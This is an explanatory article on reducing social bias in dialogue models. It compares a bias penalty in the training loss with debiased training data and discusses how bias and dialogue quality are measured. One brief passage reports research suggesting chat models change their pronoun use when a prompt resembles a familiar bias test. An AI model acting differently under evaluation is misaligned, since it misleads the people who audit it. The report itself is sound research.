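# Debiasing dialogue models: a bias penalty in the training loss compared with debiased training data

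## How dialogue models are trained and where bias can be reduced

A dialogue model is a program that reads a conversation and produces the next reply. Developers train such models on large collections of human conversation, much of it from sites like Reddit and Twitter, and the models' replies can reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote the training data. For example, a model may answer a remark about a woman more rudely than the same remark about a man. Researchers have tried to reduce this bias in two main ways. They can change the conversations the model learns from, or they can keep those conversations and add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. The penalty grows when the model treats groups of people differently. Most direct comparisons of the two methods date from 2020 to 2024 and used models far smaller than today's chat assistants.

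Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020), in *Does Gender Matter?*, divide chit-chat models into retrieval models, which pick a reply from a fixed store of sentences, and generative models, which build a reply word by word. A crude way to reduce bias in a retrieval model is to delete the biased sentences from its store. A generative model's bias is in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so a bias penalty and debiased data both work by changing the training.

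### Predicting the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DialoGPT, a Microsoft model used in later debiasing studies, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, *DialoGPT*, 2019). For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. In the smallest DialoGPT, which has 117 million parameters, each embedding has 768 numbers. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings, which is one way stereotypes get into a model.

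Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To write a reply it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Conversation needs no special machinery here. Zhang and colleagues joined the turns of each Reddit exchange into one long sequence, so that the probability of a whole response is a product:

p(response | history) = p(token 1 | history) × p(token 2 | history, token 1) × …

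The training loss is the number that training makes smaller. For nearly all language models it is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) set out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all positions. Suppose someone in a training dialogue mentions a new doctor, and the human reply is "She is very kind". With invented probabilities, the sum goes like this:

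| Token in the real reply | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| very | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kind | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The four losses add up to 7.60, so the average is 1.90. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. If the adjustment raises the probability of "kind" from 0.05 to 0.10, the last loss falls to 2.30 and the average to 1.73.

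At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. It would be the same whether the other 95 per cent of the probability at the last position went to "clever" or to "bossy". It also doesn't depend on what the model would have predicted if the doctor had been a man.

The training loss can favour a stereotype because it is lowest when the model reproduces the imbalance in its data. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on enough such sentences may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. If the next word after "The professor said that" is "he" in eight sentences out of ten and "she" in two, the model gets its lowest average loss, about 0.50, by predicting "he" with probability 0.8 and "she" with probability 0.2. An even split would raise the loss to 0.69.

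### Pretraining, fine-tuning and personas

Developers apply this loss in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses enormous amounts of general text. Fine-tuning then continues training the pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, Zhang and colleagues made versions of DialoGPT by fine-tuning GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI, on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017. For current chat models, Jurafsky and Martin describe a second stage of training on instructions paired with good responses, again with cross-entropy. In a third stage, people mark the better of two candidate responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

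The training stage at which a debiasing method is applied affects how much text it needs. Liu and colleagues trained their models from the start on some 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, so their altered data shaped everything the models learned. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, fine-tuned the already trained 117-million-parameter DialoGPT with two passes over a small set of stereotyping phrases, between 720 and 1,521 depending on the type of bias. This takes little computation, but the model learned most of its information about people in the earlier stages.

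Some dialogue models also receive a persona, a short description of a speaker that the model's replies should match. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas, each with at least five simple sentences such as "I am very shy" or "I like to build model spaceships". Other workers played these characters and chatted in pairs, producing 162,064 utterances. In the simplest generative version, the researchers put the persona text before the conversation and trained with the usual loss. The persona is then part of the context, and a model can learn stereotypes from it as it can from any other text. The system prompt of a current chat model, which the developer places before the user's message without showing it to the user, works in much the same way.

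### What counts as bias, and towards whom

*Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of bias in a generative model trained on Twitter conversations. The model gave a friendly reply to the message "Really wishes he could take at least one step on this husker floor", saying it was sure "he's going to be a great guest". When the researchers changed only "he" to "she" in the message, the model replied with a small put-down, saying it was sure "she's a little jealous".

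Parallel messages are two messages that are identical except for the words naming a group. A single pair is weak evidence of bias because almost any change of wording can affect the reply, so researchers compare averages over many thousands of pairs.

In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) define social bias as a skew with undesirable effects. The text itself may demean or stereotype a group, or the system may serve one group worse than another. They give the example of an educational chatbot that drives away students of one ethnicity by responding more negatively to topics about that ethnicity. They also concede that most studies define bias loosely, as some inequality between groups, and then measure a proxy such as sentiment.

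The definition of bias matters because some differences between replies are harmless. Liu and colleagues count "actress" in a reply about a woman as a reasonable gender feature and "jealous", in the reply above, as a biased one. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) use "bias" more broadly, for any statistical difference between texts about or by different genders beyond openly gendered words like pronouns and names. If a method removed all bias in this sense, nobody could tell replies apart by gender except by those words. The people who build these methods disagree about whether that is the goal or an unwanted side effect.

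Dinan and colleagues also separate three directions in which gender can affect what someone says, and the same division works for other groups:

- **Bias about** the person under discussion. The "he"/"she" pair is a case of this.
- **Bias in speaking as** someone. A model with a woman's persona might bring up family where the same model with a man's persona brings up work.
- **Bias in speaking to** someone. A model might answer the same question more curtly once the user has mentioned being a woman.

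The sentence "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" has a female speaker and a male addressee, and it is not about a third person. To test or correct bias, a developer has to vary the words in the message for bias about the people discussed, the persona for bias linked to the speaker, and the cues about the user for bias toward the addressee. Most research has studied bias about the people discussed. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because the group and the sign of bias then both appear in the text. Liu and colleagues add that this kind of bias exists whether or not the model knows anything about the speakers.

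### Two changes to one formula

Write D for the training dialogues and L(D) for the average next-token loss over them. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make L(D) small. The two approaches change different parts of this:

Data debiasing: minimise L(D′)

Bias penalty: minimise L(D) + λ × B

In data debiasing, the developer filters, rebalances, rewrites or enlarges a set of dialogues or personas to produce D′, and leaves the loss unchanged. A common form is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of training dialogues with the target terms, the words that name a group, swapped for those of another group. Liu and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of each Twitter exchange that contained gender words, which increased their data from about 2.58 million exchanges to 4.20 million.

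A bias penalty leaves the dialogues unchanged and adds a term, λB, to the training loss. B is computed from the model during training and grows when the model treats groups differently in a specified way. The weight λ sets how much B counts relative to the ordinary loss. The same researchers tried a penalty on the distance between the embeddings of paired words such as "he" and "she", with a weight of 0.5. Barikeri and colleagues weighted both terms, and at positions where a listed word appeared, the settings they searched gave the bias term between 1,000 and 100,000 times the weight of the ordinary loss. These ratios are hard to interpret on their own because the two terms are on different scales, but they suggest that λ has no natural value and that researchers have to find it by trial.

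In the professor example, adding swapped copies of all ten sentences gives ten cases of "he" and ten of "she", so the best prediction becomes 0.5 for each. Suppose the developer instead keeps the original ten sentences and uses the penalty, with B as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two pronouns. The total loss is then lowest when "he" has a probability of 0.7 if λ is 0.1, 0.6 if λ is 0.2, and 0.5 if λ is 0.3 or more. Changing the data can also produce a partial reduction, since adding swapped copies of a representative half of the sentences brings "he" down to 0.6.

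A bias penalty and gender-swapped training data can lead to the same pronoun probabilities but different models, because a dialogue model also predicts many other words. Swapping the gender in a copy of a sentence changes the context for every later word, so the model is also trained to say about female professors what people originally said about male ones. The penalty acts directly only on the probabilities of "he" and "she", so the model still learns what to say after "she" from the original text.

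Data debiasing changes which examples the model imitates, in the hope that it will then treat groups equally. Nothing in L(D′) compares the model's replies to two parallel messages, so a model can fit the enlarged data fairly well and still answer them differently. A bias penalty adds a measure of this difference directly to the loss, but training may lower it in an unintended way. For example, a model that gives everyone the same dull reply scores perfectly on any measure of difference between groups, and only the ordinary loss discourages this.

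In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches on a simpler kind of model, a classifier that judges whether a comment is toxic. Their baseline rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent. One approach added to the training set copies of comments with the identity term swapped, and the other penalised differences between the model's scores for a comment and its swapped copy. In their view the penalty "explicitly guides" the model towards similar outputs, and developers can adjust its strength. Their abstract lists the penalty, but not the added data, among the methods that addressed the problem. The comparison applies only partly to dialogue, because equal outputs are easy to define for a classifier that gives each comment one score, but two replies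 can differ in many ways, most of them harmless.

The two approaches also need different data. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022), a theoretical paper with experiments on image classifiers, points out that a penalty on inconsistent predictions can use examples with no known correct answer. In dialogue, CDA has to supply a reply to each swapped message, usually by swapping the words in the human reply too, and the new reply may be one that nobody would give. A penalty that compares the model's own outputs for the two messages doesn't need such a reply. Liu and colleagues offer a more practical reason for penalties, which is that developers sometimes can't alter the training data because they have no access to it. That case seems to me too narrow to settle much, since adding a penalty still means training on some dialogue.

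Swapped training data and a bias penalty both depend on someone first deciding which pairs of phrases deserve equal treatment, and a mistake in that decision carries over into either method. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so requiring a model to score them alike would be a disservice to gay people.

### Combining the approaches, and what both require

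A developer can combine the two methods by minimising L(D′) + λ × B, and some have done so with little comment. Zhang and colleagues trained DialoGPT on Reddit exchanges after removing those whose responses matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and excluding whole forums likely to contain such phrases. When Barikeri and colleagues added their penalties to DialoGPT, they were therefore starting with a model trained on partly cleaned data. They still found significant bias in it against Jews and Muslims relative to Christians. They attribute this to religious stereotypes that often appear in inoffensive text, where a group and a trait are simply mentioned together and a blocklist cannot catch them.

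Adding a penalty doesn't require anyone to rewrite dialogue, but most penalties still depend on word lists or labelled text, which take work to prepare. Barikeri and colleagues paired target terms by hand ("muslim" with "christian", for example) and used sociological literature to help draw up attribute terms, words for traits or roles stereotypically tied to a group. Three annotators then labelled thousands of Reddit comments. Liu and colleagues wanted a penalty that could learn to recognise biased content without hand-written rules, but to train it they needed a list of gender words to find relevant utterances, and then filters for offensive language, strong sentiment, and career and family words to discard the suspect ones.

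CDA needs much the same lists of paired words, so the saving in labour is smaller than it appears from the formulas. The lists also limit which words either approach can address. Dinan and colleagues object that such lists fail to separate the three directions of bias and contain only openly gendered words, usually in male–female pairs. Many other words are used more often for one gender. In the Wikipedia biographies they analysed, "presiding" was over-represented for men and "cooking" for women, and swapping "he" for "she" changes neither word.

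## Measuring bias and dialogue quality

To find out whether a bias penalty or a changed dataset worked, researchers test the model before and after debiasing. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Choose the groups to compare and a score to compare them on, such as the share of replies that are offensive.
2. Prepare test items in matched versions that differ only in the target terms, and keep them out of the training data.
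3. Score the original model, then score the debiased model on the same items.
4. Test both models on ordinary dialogue, in case debiasing made the replies worse.

Any further training changes a model, so a debiased model is best compared with a copy that had the same training without the debiasing. Liu and colleagues trained their plain and debiased Twitter models in the same setting. Barikeri and colleagues compared their debiased versions of DialoGPT with the original model, so their results mix the effect of debiasing with the effect of extra training on stereotyping phrases.

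### The parallel-message test

Liu and colleagues define fairness through parallel messages. For a chosen score, a model is fair to groups A and B if its replies have the same average score for both versions of the messages:

average score of replies to version A = average score of replies to version B

The gender test uses 300,000 pairs of messages, made by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in Twitter messages. The race test uses another 300,000 pairs, but these actually compare dialects, for example by changing "this" to "dis" to represent African American English. The race test therefore measures how a model responds to the way a user writes, while the gender test mostly measures how it responds to the people a message mentions.

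The researchers scored the replies in several ways:

- **Offence.** A classifier labels each reply as offensive or not, and the score is the share of offensive replies.
- **Sentiment.** A program called VADER rates each reply from −1 to 1. Short replies are hard to rate, so the researchers counted only those above 0.8 as positive and those below −0.8 as negative.
- **Attribute words.** This score is the average number of words per reply from a list, such as career words or family words.

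Even a fair model would show small gaps by chance, so they then applied a Z-test:

Z = (mean A − mean B) / √(variance A / n + variance B / n)

The denominator is the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance with n pairs. If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a fair model would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time, so researchers call the gap statistically significant.

One of the models they tested in 2020 was a generative model with a three-layer network. It gave offensive replies to 36.763 per cent of the male messages and 40.098 per cent of the female ones. For a yes-or-no score with proportion p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which gives 0.2325 and 0.2402. So:

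Z = (0.36763 − 0.40098) / √((0.2325 + 0.2402) / 300,000) = −0.03335 / 0.001255 ≈ −26.6

A gap of this size is almost impossible by chance. The other model was a small retrieval model, and it showed the same pattern:

| Score | Generative: male | Generative: female | Retrieval: male | Retrieval: female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | 11.68% | 10.88% |
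| Negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | 1.86% | 1.96% |
| Career words per reply | 0.0034 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 | 0.0084 |
| Family words per reply | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.138 | 0.147 |

All these gaps are significant except the generative model's gap in career words. In the dialect test, the retrieval model gave offensive replies to 12.4 per cent of messages in standard English and 16.4 per cent of messages with African American English words.

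Z grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so it doesn't measure how large a bias is. The offence gap behind the Z of −26.6 is 3.3 percentage points, or about one extra offensive reply in thirty. That is a real bias, but arguably a smaller problem than the overall rate of offensive replies, which is more than a third for either gender.

A model that gives everyone the same dull reply passes this test, because its Z is zero. One of the debiased models that Liu and colleagues trained came close to doing this. Opposite biases can also cancel out in the averages. If a model's replies are ruder about women in sport and ruder by the same amount about men in childcare, the average could be the same for both genders.

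The results also depend on the word list and the classifier. The gender list pairs "governor" with "matron" and "bachelor" with "spinster", so swapping these words changes more than gender. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) points out that toxicity and sentiment classifiers disproportionately flag African American English. If a model adopts the user's dialect in its replies, the classifier may cause some of the measured gap in offence.

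### Perplexity and tests on swapped sentences

Other tests measure the probability that the model assigns to sentences supplied by the researchers, rather than examining the model's replies. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. The reply "She is very kind" in the earlier example had an average loss of 1.90, so its perplexity is about 6.7. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing between 6.7 equally likely tokens.

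Barikeri and colleagues took stereotyping phrases from Reddit, such as "everyone knows jews are greedy", and made a copy of each with the dominant group in place of the minority ("christians" for "jews"). They computed the perplexity of both versions, dropped pairs with extreme values and compared the rest with a t-test. For matched pairs, the formula is:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

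The difference is the perplexity of the original phrase minus that of its swapped copy. A negative t therefore means that the model gives the negative stereotype a higher probability when it is about the minority group, and a positive t means that the probability is higher when it is about the dominant group. Ideally, t is near zero. A large positive t after debiasing is a sign of overcorrection, where a bias against the minority group has become a bias against the dominant group.

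One weakness of this test for comparing debiasing methods is that a sentence's perplexity includes the probability of the target term, so t can be negative just because "jews" is more likely than "christians" in that position. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes two other tests that address this. One corrects for how probable each target term was initially, and the other scores only the words the two sentences share. The Reddit test does neither, so a penalty that equalises the probabilities of "jews" and "christians" could improve its score without changing what the model predicts after either word.

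A t-test compares two groups. For more, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *More than Minorities and Majorities*, use the F-statistic:

F = variation between the group averages / variation within the groups

Each kind of variation is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom: the number of groups minus one for the top, and the number of observations minus the number of groups for the bottom. If the groups don't differ, F should be around 1. Zhao and colleagues give these perplexities from the 117-million-parameter DialoGPT for two sentences, one about violent crime and one about poverty and murder:

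| Group in the sentence | Violent crime | Poverty and murder |
|---|---|---|
| Blacks | 159.7 | 1,104.7 |
| Whites | 196.6 | 622.7 |
| Latinos | 129.3 | 730.6 |
| Asians | 29.3 | 457.9 |

The model assigns the first sentence a far higher probability when it is about Asians than when it is about any other group, yet F for the whole table is only 0.25. F is low because the second sentence has a much higher perplexity for every group, which inflates the variation within groups. A version of the test that removes the difference between sentences gives an F of 1.7. Two sentences are far too few to prove anything, but the same problem affects a full test set because Zhao and colleagues' formula does not account for which sentences match.

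This may be why their scores for the original DialoGPT are so low. None of the five is significant at the 5 per cent level they chose. The highest is 2.46, for gender, where F must reach about 3.0 with three groups and a few hundred sentences. The model may well be biased in all five dimensions, as they say, but these F values don't establish it.

All the perplexity tests measure only which of two supplied sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and a chatbot might never write either one. They don't measure how it would answer a user who wrote such a sentence, or whether it would be rude to a Muslim user who asked about the weather.

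### Why a non-significant result doesn't show that bias is absent

The Reddit test sets contain between 235 and 254 phrases for each type of bias. If a model had a real bias equal to a tenth of the standard deviation of the pair differences, a test with 240 pairs would detect it about one time in three, because the expected t is about 1.5 in absolute value and significance requires 1.97. The bias would have to be almost twice as large for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

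In their Twitter results, Liu and colleagues found an offence gap of 3.3 percentage points in 300,000 pairs. The same gap in 240 pairs would have given a Z of about −0.75, which is not significant. Barikeri and colleagues found that DialoGPT's gender bias was in the stereotypical direction but not significant, and this doesn't mean that the model had no gender bias.

To show that debiasing worked, researchers should also test the change in bias directly, by checking whether the gap for each pair of sentences shrank. Finding a significant bias before debiasing and not after is not enough, because a change in t from −2.1 to −1.8 crosses the significance threshold but could easily be noise.

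Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a bias is small. They choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) used a margin of 0.10 standard deviations to test whether eight large language models favoured people with elite Chilean surnames, for example in hiring. Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no significant preference for elite surnames, but failed because their estimates were too imprecise.

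A set of 240 phrases is too small for any model to pass with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations of the pair differences, because even if the measured difference were zero, the 90 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.107 standard deviations on each side. Zhao and colleagues warn that scores close to zero don't show that a model is perfectly fair, because their dataset covers a limited number of examples and types of bias.

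### Whether bias scores predict behaviour in real use

Researchers call a bias measure intrinsic if it comes from a model's embeddings or word probabilities, and extrinsic if it comes from a task the model performs. The perplexity tests are intrinsic. The parallel-message test is closer to real use because it scores replies, although the messages are artificial.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in applications. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They made embeddings more or less biased, used them to build hundreds of systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how much the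 systems' accuracy differed between groups. They found no correlation between the two kinds of bias that held across tasks and languages, and in some conditions the correlation was negative.

These were classification systems built on simple embeddings, so the result doesn't transfer directly to dialogue, but it is a good reason not to judge a penalty on embeddings by how much the embeddings improve.

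Later studies suggest that mismatched tests explain part of the result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measures. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns, but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), however, a strong correlation vanished once the researchers computed the intrinsic score on a different dataset. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) covered 19 language models and found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures don't necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches and noisy data. Delobelle and colleagues found that many bias scores depend heavily on the choice of sentence templates and word lists. They recommend testing models on the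 tasks they will perform and avoiding embedding-based scores.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) studied larger models that write longer texts. They compared three standard measures of gender and occupation bias with the same measures applied to realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. Among three Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the 13-billion model was the least biased on all three standard measures. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, where chance alone would predict three. Results were also inconsistent from one realistic task to another. The study covers only seven models, so it can't rule out a modest relationship between the standard and realistic results. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues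 conclude that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, it found a correlation of at least 0.94 between gender bias measured from the probabilities of possible answers and gender bias measured from the answers the models gave to prompts. But the correlation was calculated across 40 occupations within each model, so it shows that a model that links nurses with women before prompting still does so afterwards, not that the model with the better score will be less biased in use. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 per cent with a simple prompt, although the pattern across occupations hardly changed. Both measurements also used the same sentences, which is the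 condition under which *Choose Your Lenses* also found a correlation.

For recent chat models, the link between what a model associates with a group and how it acts looks weak. Abdullah X asked models to guess people's social status from their surnames, and separately to score matched applications. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet scored the applications practically equally. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and biased decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the individual cases are more informative than the average.

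Even tests of a model's answers give conflicting results. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten such tests on ten large chat models, including GPT-5.2. Eight tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W was 0.07, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). The direction of the bias also varied with the test format. The models tended to favour women when choosing between equally qualified candidates, but followed the usual stereotypes when writing freely about imaginary people. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the tests' small size, 12 to 40 items each. However, adding six weaker models made several of the tests more reliable without bringing their rankings into agreement, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

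Chat models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models tended to use "he" less and "they" more when prompts resembled familiar bias tests. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that a good score on a well-known benchmark may overstate how neutral a model is in ordinary conversation.

A before-and-after test avoids some of these difficulties because it compares a model with its earlier version on the same items. It can show that debiasing changed the measured behaviour. To claim that a chatbot now treats its users more fairly, developers would also need to score its replies in conversations like those it will have, preferably with a measure that the debiasing method didn't directly optimise.

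### Measures of dialogue quality

The common measures of dialogue quality are:

- **Perplexity on ordinary conversation.** The calculation is the same as before, but on real dialogue that the model didn't see in training. A rise after debiasing means that the model has become worse at predicting what people say.
- **BLEU.** This score, from 0 to 100, measures how many short runs of words a reply shares with replies that people wrote. BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four words. Good replies to the same message can have few words in common, so scores in open conversation are very low. In the Barikeri and colleagues experiments, the original DialoGPT scored 1.58, even with five human replies to match against.
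- **Distinct.** Distinct-1 is the number of different words in all the replies divided by the total number of words, and Distinct-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. If a model replies "I don't know" to 100 messages, it uses 3 different words out of 300, so Distinct-1 is 1 per cent. After 200 messages it is 0.5 per cent. Scores are therefore only comparable between sets of similar size.
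- **Dialogue state tracking.** The model has to keep track of what a user wants, for example a cheap restaurant in the city centre. Researchers report accuracy or F1, a score that falls both when the model records wishes the user never expressed and when it misses real ones. F1 has nothing to do with the F-statistic.
- **Human ratings.** People judge whether a reply fits the conversation (relevance) and whether the model is interesting to talk to (engagingness).

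Dialogue state tracking is a weak test of a chatbot because it doesn't involve writing replies. Barikeri and colleagues also trained each debiased model further on the tracking task before testing it, which may have repaired some of the damage from debiasing. Human ratings come closest to measuring what users care about, but they are expensive, and raters disagree. The automatic scores can be run on every version of a model, but they can miss bad replies. A reply can share words with a human one and still be tedious, and a model can score well on Distinct by producing nonsense with varied wording.

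## Changing the training data and the personas

The simplest way to debias training data is to delete the dialogues that look biased. Developers can also add copies of dialogues with the groups swapped, balance the personas, or pay people to write new dialogues. They can also keep all the dialogues and label the replies by kind, so that the model learns to produce whichever kind is requested. None of these methods changes the training loss.

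Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Queens are Powerful too*, tried nearly all of these on LIGHT, a collection of some 11,000 conversations between characters in a fantasy adventure game. Crowdworkers produced LIGHT in stages. They invented characters such as "farmer" and "witch", wrote a persona for each, and then paired up to play the characters and chat. The researchers counted the gendered words in six dialogue datasets and chose LIGHT because it had the largest male share:

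| Dataset | Male share of gendered words |
|---|---|
| LIGHT | 73.4% |
| Reddit | 69.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 65.9% |
| Daily Dialog | 59.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 53.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 50.1% |

ConvAI2, an extended version of the crowdsourced persona chats that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2018, shows that persona dialogues don't have to be skewed. In LIGHT, the imbalance starts with the characters. Annotators counted 1.6 times as many male characters (258) as female ones (159), and another 1,460 had no stated gender. The personas refer to men nearly three times as often as to women, which suggests that many characters are defined by their relationships to men. In one persona, a wife cooks and cleans for her husband, and the worker who played her talked to a merchant about little except cleaning.

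A model fine-tuned on these conversations exaggerated the imbalance. The model was small, with 87.5 million parameters according to Eaton and Naghavi (2022), who repeated the experiment in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*. In test conversations where the only gendered words in the human reply were female, nearly 78 per cent of the gendered words in the model's replies were male. In one of them, after a character gave her name as Abigail, the model replied, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

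### Filtering

Dinan and colleagues first filtered the personas. Three annotators read each one and marked any that seemed offensive. The researchers deleted every persona that at least one annotator had marked, just over 2 per cent of the total, along with the associated dialogues. However, the annotators marked none of the stereotyped personas that the paper prints as examples, including a mother of eight who spends every day tending to her children and a farmer's wife who thinks her husband stays with her out of duty.

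The annotators are hard to blame, because a single description of a mother of eight isn't offensive. The stereotype comes from having many such women in the data and few in other roles, which a filter that checks one text at a time can't detect.

Blocklists have the same weakness, as the religious bias left in DialoGPT showed. Barikeri and colleagues mention, for example, the stereotype of Jews playing violins. They found no significant bias for race or sexual orientation, and they suspect that the blocklist had removed much of it, because these prejudices more often appear in openly offensive language. That is plausible, but they had no version of DialoGPT trained without the blocklist for comparison.

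*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found similar evidence in C4, a much larger dataset of 365 million web pages used in pretraining. C4's makers had discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. In the remaining text, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". A question-answering model's answers were skewed the same way on questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The gap in the text was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources can affect bias in a way that a blocklist doesn't address.

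Filters also delete harmless text. C4's blocklist removed about 8 per cent of pages but 21 per cent of the tokens, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31 per cent of the removed pages were largely sexual. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed.

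A model trained on the filtered text then has fewer examples involving these groups to learn from. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters) on online comments that people had labelled non-toxic. They also tried methods that steer the model away from toxic words as it writes. Perplexity rose on all kinds of harmless tweets, but it rose most on those in African American English and those with words like "gay" or "Muslim". The largest increases, such as a fourfold rise for tweets that mention minorities, come from the steering methods, so they probably overstate the damage from filtering alone.

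Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities because it is aimed at them. Removing comments labeled toxic therefore also removes ordinary comments by and about minorities. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of tweets found that all the detoxified models tended to change the subject after a prompt in African American English. A chatbot that does this could answer some users worse than others, which is itself a form of bias.

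### Swapping target terms

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) has four steps:

1. List pairs of target terms, such as "king" and "queen".
2. Copy every dialogue that contains a listed word.
3. Replace each listed word in the copy with its partner.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

Here is an invented exchange in the style of LIGHT, with a list that pairs "her" with "his":

| | Original | Swapped copy |
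|---|---|---|
| First speaker | The queen is ill. Who will look after her? | The king is ill. Who will look after his? |
| Second speaker | Her sister will. She is a healer. | His brother will. He is a healer. |

The second speaker's line works well. It gives the model an example of a male healer who looks after a sick relative, and the rest of the sentence reads like something a person might have written. The first speaker's line is ungrammatical because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". Pairing "her" with "him" would fix this line but break the other one ("Him brother will"). A plain word list can't choose the right pronoun each time, but a program that identifies parts of speech could.

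Other swaps produce grammatical sentences with wrong information. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, give the example of "She needs to see a gynecologist", and note that most debiasing algorithms have trouble recognising such sentences. Similarly, changing "six wives" to "six husbands" in a conversation about Henry VIII would introduce a factual error. The loss treats these copies like any other text, so the model trains on the errors too.

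The word list also limits how far CDA can balance the data. Suppose that a share m of the gendered words in a dataset are male, and that the list has partners for a share c of them, the same for both genders. Every word without a partner appears unchanged in the copy, so after CDA:

new male share = m − c × (m − 0.5)

For LIGHT, m is 0.734. A complete list would bring the male share to exactly 50 per cent, but if c is 0.8, the share only falls to about 54.7 per cent. Eaton and Naghavi report that the list of gendered words for LIGHT has 1,049 entries and the swap list has 421. The shorter list may well cover most of the common words. But the first version of *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) notes that even the gendered list lacks "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT. CDA doesn't swap these words, and the count of gendered words misses them too.

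Some later work calls this procedure CTDA, to distinguish it from CADA, which swaps the attribute terms instead. Barikeri and colleagues used CTDA, turning phrases like "that Muslim is dangerous" into "that Christian is dangerous". CADA might produce "that Muslim is peaceful". Both weaken the link between Muslims and danger, but CTDA does so by also teaching the model an insult about Christians, which seems undesirable in a chatbot. CADA avoids this, but it needs a list of opposites, and many attribute terms, such as "nurse", have no obvious opposite. Both methods leave the original insult in the training data.

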